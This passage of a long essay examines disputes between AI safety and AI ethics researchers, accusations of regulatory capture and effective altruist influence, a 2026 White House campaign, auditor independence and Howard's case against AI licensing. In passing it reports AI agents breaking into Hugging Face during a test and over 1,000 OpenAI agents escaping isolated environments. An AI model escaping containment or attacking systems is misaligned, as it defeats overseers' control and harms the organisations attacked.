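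The links between specialists on the two sides are also fragile, since about 5% of papers provide more than 85% of them. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of specialists' collaborations that stayed within one side rose to 90.7%.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, compares what AI safety and AI ethics papers study. Across 69,290 papers from ten conferences, the share on safety grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

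Some of this gap comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told their language model to classify work on discrimination as ethics, and work on misuse and loss of control as safety, so a paper mainly about racial bias could hardly count as safety. They acknowledge that the definitions are a design choice, and defend theirs as the ones that governments and companies now use. Their evidence on companies doesn't depend on the classification. Most of the leading developers' safety policies specify what a company must do if a model could help make weapons of mass destruction, attack computer systems or escape control, but include no such requirement for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions.

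### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many AI ethics researchers think that the focus on extinction takes attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Some people who warn about extinction have invited this criticism. In 2023 Tegmark answered a question about biometric surveillance by saying that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter".

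Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or praised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. People were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

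The experiments could have missed a real effect, but only a fairly small one. An experiment of average size here, with 3,600 people split evenly among four groups, would usually detect a shift of about 0.13 standard deviations. That is typically a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale of worry.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines use up a fixed supply of concern. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and it doesn't show whether officials, journalists and funders neglect present harms. They could do so even if readers can worry about two things at once, because newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time.

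Whether AI safety diverts money from AI ethics is harder to judge, because it depends on what donors would have done otherwise. A government that moves its AI research budget from discrimination to alignment clearly diverts money, but an effective altruist who loses interest in AI safety will more likely buy mosquito nets than pay for an audit of a hiring program. Silva and Oduro's figures show safety's share of papers growing, but that doesn't mean fewer people study ethics, since the number of papers at these conferences almost tripled between 2020 and 2025. Lawmakers don't have to choose either, as the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers both discrimination in areas such as hiring and large-scale risks from the most capable models. The company policies are the best evidence for the distraction claim, but companies might have left discrimination out anyway.

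### Attempts to join the two fields

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, published in September 2025, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people. They say they take long-term risks seriously but reject the assumption that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone decides. They think longtermists present guesses as measurements, and that longtermist calculations can't give rights proper weight, because a violation of someone's dignity can't be given a number and compared with trillions of future lives. In their view, they and longtermists can't cooperate as equals while the longtermists' method always puts preventing extinction first.

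This is a fair objection to strong longtermism, but someone who fears that AI will kill people now alive is also defending those people's rights. Loi and colleagues make a better point, that the calculations miss how human rights abuses can weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy may be unable to cooperate with others against a global threat. So even a safety researcher who cares only about extinction has a reason to care about chatbots that mislead voters, one of the problems AlgorithmWatch studies.

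Other researchers have tried to join the fields by widening the definition of safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the most common concern was how systems handle noisy or unusual data. They argue that AI safety continues older work on safe aircraft and medicines, and that tying it to extinction drives away people who could help. Their search, which ended in November 2023, left out forum posts and picked up any AI paper with words such as "robust", so it was bound to find a broader field than the one Ahmed and colleagues described. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simpler definition, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. They note that this clashes with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work.

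Roytburg and Miller propose shared conferences and research programmes, and some problems already belong to both fields. Ethics researchers want a bank to be able to explain why its software refused a loan, and safety researchers want to see whether a model has hidden aims. Both need to know what is going on inside the system, so a shared method would help both. A funder with $10 million would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

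## Power-seeking, regulatory capture and the political campaign against effective altruism

A few donors can shape a small research field without threatening anybody. Politicians and investors have made much larger claims about the power of effective altruists and the AI safety community, and they tend to run three accusations together:

- Structural power-seeking: the community keeps acting in ways that increase its power, whatever its motives.
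- Regulatory capture: companies use fear of AI to get rules that protect them from competitors.
- Conspiracy: rich donors coordinate the warnings behind the scenes and have manufactured the public's distrust of AI.

Evidence for one accusation often doesn't support the others, because people can gather power openly and for good reasons, and a company can profit from a rule that nobody conspired to pass.

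### Gathering power for good reasons

The most careful version of the power-seeking charge came from inside the community. In 2024 Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote that AI safety people are "structurally power-seeking", meaning that they tend to do things that greatly increase their power. He did not accuse them of being selfish, and he pointed out that nobody gets anything done without some of this. But he thought they did more of it than most other advocacy groups. His examples were:

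- raising a lot of money
- seeking influence in governments and companies
- trying to control which values AI systems learn
- favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants
- keeping research and model weights from the public
- recruiting school and university students

In November 2026 The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, published *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, which complains that the Centre for Effective Altruism pays recent graduates to recruit on campus. Churches and political groups do this too. The magazine also says these organisers pose as undergraduates, which would be a much stronger objection. Effective altruism's funding is also about to grow. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) estimated that share sales by the big AI companies could release well over $100 billion for charity, much of it through a few funders close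 to effective altruism.

Ngo gave three reasons for the difference. AI safety people care a great deal about results, and power is an obvious way to get them. They feel an urgent responsibility, because many of them expect the rest of the world to act too late. They also concentrate on winning over elites who think alike, partly because the movement is young and its subject abstract.

He also argued that because outsiders can't see a group's motives, they judge it by its effect on the balance of power and push back even when its arguments are good. He attributed several existing conflicts to this, including anger at companies that withhold their models, suspicion of billionaire philanthropy and the rise of accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and with fewer restraints. He expected the conflicts to get harder as more people realised that control of AI was worth having, because some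 of them would be extremely good at winning such fights.

He proposed working on legitimacy, by informing the public and designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power, and caring more about whether officials are competent than about whether they already fear AI. He also wanted people to stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" that AI goes well, because someone who believes that will want to control anybody who might spoil the plan. When this provokes resistance, they worry more and try to control more.

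Several readers replied that Ngo's employer was trying to build the most powerful technology in history and would benefit if the safety community had less influence. Ngo had said that AI companies seek power too, but that everyone already expects it of them. His employer's interest is a fair reason to scrutinize his argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Others worried that "be more cooperative" could easily turn into "don't ask for laws that companies dislike". One just wanted the community to get better at winning power struggles.

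A public campaign for a law seems to me to satisfy both sides, because voters can see it and reject it. Ngo's prediction of a backlash is harder to assess. According to Mother Jones, Donald Trump posted in 2026 that the people who warn about AI are the same people who warned about climate change. He would presumably oppose a slowdown even if its supporters had little power.

### How a safety rule can protect big companies

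Suppose a rule makes every AI developer spend $5 million a year on tests and paperwork. That is 0.025% of sales for a company that sells $20 billion a year, but half of sales for a start-up that sells $10 million, so the start-up closes. If 50 such start-ups close, $500 million in annual sales moves to other companies, and one with 40% of the market gains about $200 million in sales for its $5 million. That company might well lobby for the rule even if the tests did nothing for safety.

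The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 why such rules attract support. Some American Baptists thought drinking was wrong and made the moral case for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they made money when the shops were shut.

In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI. His Baptists are the people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from competition. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. His example was the banking reform that followed the 2008 crisis, after which the biggest American banks grew bigger.

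*“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies*, a 2023 post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, argues that anyone with enough computing power can build AI, so the big companies spread panic to keep it in "safe hands", meaning their own.

The Baptists in Yandle's story may still be right, since a Sunday ban may reduce drinking even if it makes bootleggers rich. Opponents of a rule can have a financial motive too, because companies save money when nobody regulates them.

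### Whether Anthropic is doing this

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, made the best-known accusation of capture in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay describing AI as grown more than made, and not fully understood by its makers. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

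Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it". That is probably right, but it doesn't answer Sacks, because the same person can be both a Baptist, who sincerely supports a regulation, and a bootlegger, who profits from it. Albergotti also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but still calls the company hypocritical because it gains from presenting safety as a problem it can solve.

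A better test is what companies ask for. A company trying to capture its regulator would support rules that burden small rivals more than itself and resist rules that bind only the largest developers. It would also tend to change its position on regulation when its place in the market changed. If a rule benefited big companies, most of them would want it.

| Proposal | Small developers | AI companies and investors in favour | Against |
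|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024), vetoed | Exempt, unless a model cost over $100 million to train | Elon Musk; Anthropic, guardedly, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm |
| California's SB 53 (2025), now law | Exempt from the heaviest duties if annual revenue is under $500 million | Anthropic | OpenAI, Meta |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI rules (2025), dropped | Would have benefited along with everyone else | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Andreessen's firm | Anthropic |

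This record doesn't fit Sacks's charge well. Most of the largest companies fought the rules, and the rules spared the start-ups he said they were damaging. A weaker version of the charge holds up, because SB 53 makes large developers publish safety plans and Anthropic already had one, so the law cost it less than it cost its competitors. But writing such a plan is a small expense for any company of that size.

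Sam Altman of OpenAI looks a little more like a bootlegger. He asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023, when ChatGPT was far ahead, and two years later told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. By then OpenAI had many more competitors and the president disliked regulation, and either could explain his change of mind.

The best recent case for regulatory capture concerns Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. Alberto Romero's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (2026) calls it the company's most persuasive lobbying tool. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had heard about the plans. Trump then declined to sign anything that made him look like a regulator, and the review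 became voluntary. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos, which suggests its warning was sincere, though it probably also benefited from the publicity.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. *The White House's policy pivot*, in The Week, quotes the columnist Parmy Olson, who worries that a planned working group would let technology executives write the rules meant to police them. The companies that signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September face no penalty for breaking it. Capture usually means that a regulated firm shapes the rules to its own advantage, and the accord fits that definition at least as well as any state law Anthropic has supported.

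Both sides spend money on elections. Anthropic gave Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI regulation, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to *起底Anthropic（一）*, part of a very hostile series by the Hong Kong outlet HK01. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

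### Paid advisers in Washington

The conspiracy charge is based mainly on funding, and much of it goes back to an October 2023 Politico report, which Naked Capitalism quotes at length. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was using the Horizon Institute for Public Service to fund more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some seemed to be helping write bills.

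In April 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave $5.5 million for research on AI risk to RAND, a think tank that advises the government. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend it, and that September he became a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic. That April, a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, sent other policy groups a plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was not a RAND report and asked people to keep it and his name off the public internet.

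Open Philanthropy replied that it did not promote particular policies through Horizon or choose its fellows. Its spokesman argued that licensing would burden the biggest companies most. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licensing would lock in their lead, and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian agreed. A licence that every developer needs would protect that lead, but one that applies only above a high spending threshold might not.

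Outside bodies have long paid for experts in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, for example, has sent scientists there since 1973. Horizon is more worrying in one respect, because much of its money came from a single funder with a strong view of which dangers matter. A congressman who asks his AI adviser whether to worry first about extinction or facial recognition should know who pays the adviser. Alstott's request for anonymity is harder to defend, because people can't check a plan for conflicts of interest if they don't know who is behind it. But no donor dictated a law in any of these cases, and three years later the United States still has no licensing law for AI.

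### Maps of the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and the media, has traced hundreds of groups that want strict rules on AI or a halt to its development. She argues that much of their money comes from a few donors, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. She puts the total at over $1 billion and calls the movement top-down rather than grassroots. The journalist Eva Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks used Weiss-Blatt's work in November 2025 to claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI with propaganda.

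Her map is useful, and the donors don't dispute that they are large. But it shows only who paid whom, and it would look the same whether donors paid people to say things they don't believe or funded people who already believed them. Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about AI years before Open Philanthropy existed, so in his case the belief came first. The billion dollars also includes money for studying the risk, so not all of it can be counted as spending on propaganda. Holly Elmore's quarrel with Coefficient Giving doesn't look like coordination either.

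In September 2026 an online activist who posts as DataRepublican announced a map of the whole effective altruism network. The night before she published it, she explained her reasons, arguing that effective altruists let any non-zero chance of extinction outweigh everything else, so they never need to explain how AI would kill people. She added that nobody can calculate the far future, and that past movements that claimed to foresee a catastrophe used the prediction to demand obedience.

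Her doubt about calculating the far future is serious, and many philosophers share it. The rest of her criticism is less fair. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill treat the problem of tiny chances as one of the best objections to their own view, and AI researchers have written at length about how a takeover might happen. She also thinks effective altruists would be just as frightened in a world without AI. Toby Ord's 2020 estimates suggest otherwise, since he put the risk from AI this century at one in 10 and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30.

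A larger problem is that she has an answer for every reply. If someone objects that safety groups have conflicts of interest, she says effective altruists want those conflicts. If someone objects that a pause would help China, she says effective altruists don't mind. It is hard to think of anything an effective altruist could do that would count against this theory.

### The campaign of 2026

The Trump administration's quarrel with effective altruism began over a contract with Anthropic. The company refused to drop its bans on the Pentagon using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind "sanctimonious rhetoric" about effective altruism to "seize veto power" over military operations. He ordered his department to label the company a supply-chain risk and barred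 military contractors from doing business with it. The EA Forum post *Department of War* reproduces his full statement.

Hegseth was partly right, since elected governments should decide how armies fight. But Anthropic didn't have a veto by turning down a contract, because the Pentagon could use another supplier, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal shortly afterwards. Some forum readers were proud of Anthropic. One reminded them that it had not objected to autonomous weapons in principle, only to using them before the technology was reliable. Whatever its motives, the company was trying to limit a government's power over its own citizens, which fits poorly with the idea that people who fear AI want everyone under control.

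The quarrel became a campaign in September. Events moved quickly:

- On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that, by DataRepublican's count, drew 170 million views. Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned soon afterwards, according to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal.
- Three days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his essay asking for slower development, and the heads of rival companies broadly agreed.
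- On September 14 Trump told a technology conference, over the phone of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, that "the whole thing is a hoax", Scribner reported.
- That same week the Pentagon's technology office posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the official in charge of it, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.
- By September 17 the administration was running a whole series of such memes, as reported by Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.
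- In the week of September 21 a memo circulated in the White House. A Trump political adviser from outside the building had written it. Curi and Caputo report that it accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families", and that it called the Amodeis' connections "The Anthropic knot".

The New York Post joined the campaign, calling effective altruists "woke elitists" and running a story about the sex life of Nate Soares's girlfriend that barely mentioned his arguments, according to Mother Jones.

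Michael also told Fox that there was "no doubt this is a coordinated campaign" to scare people for the benefit of leading AI companies. The warnings came close together, but so did the events that prompted them, including the July break-in at Hugging Face and six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September. Showing coordination would require messages or payments that came before the warnings. A more plausible suspicion is that a slowdown binding everyone would help whichever company is ahead keep its lead. Amodei could answer this by supporting terms that let smaller companies catch up.

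The administration argued that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States, and that argument deserves an answer whoever proposes the slowdown. But much of the campaign was about other things. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the campaign as a way to discredit concerns about AI before they became law. According to The Economist's leader, in the Hindustan Times, critics found it easier to "play the nerd than the ball". The movement's makeup made it an easy target. In a 2024 survey, about 70% of its members leaned left, 69% were men and 75% were white, and their average age was 32.

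Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, argued in an essay for The Free Press that effective altruists were trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. Yáñez-Richards reported that he also compared them to Marxist-Leninists on X. Lenin's party claimed to know where history was bound to go, while effective altruists, in Sankar's view, claim to know where it will probably go. He thinks both conclude that an enlightened few must restrain everyone else for their own good.

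The comparison has some merit. Nick Bostrom's "freedom officers" would be such a vanguard, and The Economist gives a milder warning about central planners. But Sankar overlooks the difference between Lenin's party, which banned its rivals, and people who put the risk at 25% and so admit that they may well be wrong. Tegmark's 2025 statement also made strong public support a condition for building superintelligence, which a vanguard would not do. And Sankar's description would fit anyone who uses expert knowledge to argue for safety rules, including aircraft inspectors.

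The row then eased, at least in public. Trump had dinner with Amodei, called him "fantastic" and said everyone agreed, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. A few days later Trump put Sacks and Michael on a new task force to deal with the companies.

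### Who should check the models

Under the accord, companies were to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Until then, small nonprofits that grew out of the Bay Area's AI safety community had done most of this work, especially METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of that break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. It also reports METR's reply that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

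Sacks wrote that METR was too close to Anthropic to be independent, and later said on his podcast that professional auditors should do the job instead of NGOs. Soon after his first post, Anthropic announced that it would set up an outside evaluation team with the consulting firm Accenture. These details come from a Washington Post report that the Chinese-language World Journal summarised.

Replacing METR with Accenture swaps one conflict of interest for another, because Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell Claude to its clients and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use this case to argue that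 evaluators should not depend on the companies they evaluate. They also cite research showing that such incentives bias financial audits in favour of management.

Evaluators need skill as well as independence. Researchers told NPR that evaluators still struggle to predict how a model will behave outside its tests, and the people who know most about testing these models usually come from AI companies or safety groups. An ordinary audit firm would have to hire the same people or work without their expertise.

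Government evaluators aren't obviously more independent. In November, staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). One solution would be for the companies to pay into a common fund and for someone else to choose which evaluator tests which model.

Outside evaluators' access to AI companies may matter more than anyone's affiliations. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they had talked to outside evaluators, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Six AI companies have since promised to hire an external auditor by December 31. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model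 safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### When a funding tie is a reason for doubt

Funding ties matter most when people have to take someone's word for something. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous. A neutral evaluator passes 95% of the safe ones and mistakenly passes 20% of the dangerous ones, so a model it approves is safe about 83% of the time. Another evaluator, afraid of losing its client, passes the same share of safe models but 80% of the dangerous ones. A model it approves is safe only about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% chance before any evaluation. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests, so it is fair to ask who funds the evaluator.

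Who funded an argument matters less when anyone can check it. If Moskovitz pays for an essay on why a capable AI might resist being switched off, readers can look for mistakes themselves. His funding may explain why they are reading this essay and not another, but it doesn't make the essay wrong.

Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic raises the worry that a group he helps to fund would be too kind to the company. The same critics say that the groups he funds exaggerate the dangers of AI. Both could be true if METR exaggerated the dangers of AI in general but was lenient towards Anthropic. Comparing what it publishes about Anthropic with what it publishes about OpenAI and Google could test this.

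Membership of a movement is weaker evidence of bias than money. Coxon spent formative years among rationalists in London, which is a reason to ask whether he was predisposed to believe the worst, but not a reason to think that AI is safe. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* calls much of the popular version of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (ERL) absurd, but adds that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine". Most of the September material doesn't raise a reasonable doubt. Whom Soares is dating and how many shrimp another effective altruist thinks are worth a human are irrelevant to estimates of the danger.

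Critics on the left also make claims about motive. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the philosophy gives very rich people a moral excuse for getting richer. It cites Bankman-Fried, who more or less admitted this, but says the charge is not true of everyone in the movement.

The accusers also have ties. Palantir supplies software to the military and had a partnership to bring Claude to it. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of Trump's AI task force, was formerly managing partner of Andreessen's firm. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still held stakes in hundreds of companies linked to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest. Anyone who rejects METR's findings because of its ties should be at least as suspicious of people who profit when AI is unregulated. It makes more sense to disclose both sides' ties and then assess their arguments.

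### Whether donors manufactured the public's distrust

Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI products did more good than harm. If donors had caused the difference, distrust should be greatest where they spent most. But an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which has the same figures for China and the United States, found 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, where these donors have spent far less on public campaigns. Indonesia was at 80%. People in fast-growing Asian countries seem to be more hopeful about AI than people in rich Western ones, regardless of Moskovitz's spending.

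According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. Open Philanthropy had spent heavily on AI risk before 2023 with no visible effect on these numbers. ChatGPT and the public warnings about extinction then arrived together, and the poll data don't distinguish their effects.

People also worry about things the donors don't emphasise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people are afraid of cheating, bias and losing their jobs. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

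Fear of extinction has also spread, and the safety community deserves some of the credit or blame. A Politico poll in September 2026 found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Nolan and Forlini report that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its attacks. The attacks may not have caused that growth, because Coxon's warning reached an enormous audience in the same weeks, but they didn't stop it. In an Ipsos poll published in March, six months before Coxon resigned, 66% of American adults already agreed that AI development should slow down.

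Donors paid for research and advocacy that made people take the danger from AI more seriously, as donors to every cause try to do. That counts as manufacturing distrust only if the warnings were false or the people giving them didn't believe them. By September the public had also seen AI agents break into a real company, an event donors had no part in.

### How the accused replied

Peter Singer told the AP, in *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, that it was "a complete mischaracterization" to say the movement is all about slowing AI. He thinks AI safety isn't its majority concern. In his own article, Singer says that the White House memo exaggerates his importance and digs up his most controversial opinions on unrelated subjects without showing that they influenced anyone. He is more alarmed that Trump is turning AI safety into a partisan issue, as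 Trump did with climate change, because the world would have to cooperate to reduce either danger.

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that effective altruism's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the movement should explain them better. He sees the attention as a chance to be more open, and says it would be false to treat effective altruism and AI safety as the same thing, Khaleej Times reported.

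Brad Carson, a former congressman who co-founded the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave the most combative reply. He said that Trump's allies were trying to smear anyone who wanted meaningful regulation of AI, and that his side had already won over the public. Carson also runs Public First Action, the group to which Anthropic gave $40 million, so it is reasonable to ask whose idea of regulation he would promote. Polls support his claim about the public, but they are much weaker evidence that people who want AI slowed down would also trust Anthropic to help write the rules.

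## Control and openness as rival answers to danger

Shyam Sankar accuses effective altruists of wanting control of AI, while many people who fear AI say they only want somebody to stay in control of the machines. They are using one word for different things:

- Control over AI systems: people can see what an AI is doing, correct it and switch it off.
- Control over companies: governments or outside inspectors can examine what a developer is building and stop it if necessary.
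- Control over the public: rules limit which AI models ordinary people may have, or what they may do with them.

Society controls cars in all three ways. A car must have brakes, its maker must meet safety standards, and its driver needs a licence. A kettle must switch itself off when it boils dry, and its maker must meet safety standards, but its user doesn't need a licence.

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin argued for AI tools that respond to what a person wants, because a system that runs by itself is more likely to go rogue. In February 2026 he rebuked the developer of an independent AI agent for putting more distance between humans and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. He would let international bodies slow all the world's large AI data centres in an emergency, but he opposes spy chips in people's laptops and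 rejects central control as a route to safety.

People who disagree sharply about the future of AI can also agree on this combination. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) lists views shared by forecasters who expect superintelligence within years and sceptics who expect slow change. Both sides think that AI should not run critical systems by itself, that developers should be open about their work and accept independent audits, and that nobody should let AI improve itself unmonitored. None of these measures restricts the public's access to AI.

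The distinction between controlling AI and controlling people is hardest to maintain with open weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a company that releases the weights gives up control over what the copies do. If a copy in the wrong hands could kill millions of people, controlling the AI would mean controlling who has it. A government can also restrict people's access to AI through the company that provides it. In 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two strongest models, and the company disabled them for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

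### Howard's case against licensing

In July 2023 the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for the most capable models and suggested that governments might license such models. Jeremy Howard (2023) replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that this could undo the gains of the Enlightenment, when societies began to trust ordinary people with education and the vote.

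Howard doesn't assume that AI will be weak. If its progress stalls, he thinks, licensing would be an unnecessary nuisance that society could live with. His argument is about what happens if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history:

1. A powerful model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that it will do no harm except by stopping people from using it directly.
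2. Licensing would therefore leave the full models with a few companies and governments, while everyone else got a restricted service.
3. People who hold that much more power than everyone else abuse it.
4. Society defends itself better when everyone has access.

Howard is right that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is safe. But a company that sells access to a chatbot can still prevent some misuse by refusing requests, keeping records and closing accounts.

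Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it, so the law should regulate only use. Later events count against this. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that over several months more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped environments that should have isolated them from each other and the internet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside the company, so a law about products would not have covered them. Howard could answer that testing an agent is a kind of use, but then a law about use would have to cover what happens inside the laboratory.

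The second premise, that licensing concentrates power, is plausible. Newcomers would need permission to compete, and companies with full access to the best models could use them to build better ones. The board that granted the licences would also be extremely powerful. But the United States has never had such a law, and the market is concentrated anyway. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses bought through developer interfaces. Companies can also create Howard's two-tier world without a licensing law. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, some researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing whether to keep their most capable models from the public.

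Howard thought limits on computing power would be impossible to enforce without monitoring everyone's computers, because the chips that train AI also run video games and gamers could pool theirs over the internet. Groups have since trained models this way, but those they have released are much smaller than the leading companies' models. A government that wanted to slow the largest projects would not need to monitor home computers.

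Howard argues both that models will leak and that licensing will concentrate power. He reconciles the two claims by saying that the leaks would go to spies, criminals and rich companies, while law-abiding people went without. This is a good argument against restricting a model and then guarding it badly.

History amply supports the third premise, that people abuse concentrated power. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone isn't a catastrophe, and that anyone predicting catastrophe has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. Howard's explanation is that a company or state could use AI to shape people's beliefs and watch them so closely that even revolt would be useless. Distributing AI widely doesn't reliably prevent this. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six AI systems in countries from the United States to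 China. It finds that central systems run by security agencies often escape formal oversight, but that fragmented ones can also help authoritarians, because responsibility is divided among so many people that nobody has to answer for the result.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that broad access makes society safer. Howard writes that "most people are not Bad Guys", and that an AI able to find a weakness for an attacker could find it for a defender too. This has often worked in software, where thousands of volunteers find and fix flaws in programs that anyone can read. But defenders must also fix the weaknesses they find. Suppose a hospital's computers have 100 flaws and the staff have a 99% chance of fixing each one in time. The chance that they fix all of them is only 37%, and an attacker needs just one unfixed flaw. Howard admits that securing every machine that can print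 DNA would be a big job, but says it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

He also argued that there was time to learn before making laws, citing an estimate that transformative artificial general intelligence had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Progress since then has made that figure look much too low, which weakens his case for waiting but not his opposition to licensing.

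### Dynamism and stasis

Helen Toner took the warnings about AI more seriously than Howard but reached some of the same conclusions. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) thinks critics are wrong to call AI safety people opposed to technology or risk, because the ones she knows are early adopters who like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. She thinks a better criticism comes from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which contrasts dynamism, a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, with stasis, a regulated world that values stability and control.

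Toner doesn't think AI safety is stasist by nature, but she finds stasist habits in it. Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance is her most extreme example. The others are:

- assuming that fewer leading AI projects would be better, and perhaps only one
- trying to prevent misuse mainly by keeping dangerous technology out of most people's hands
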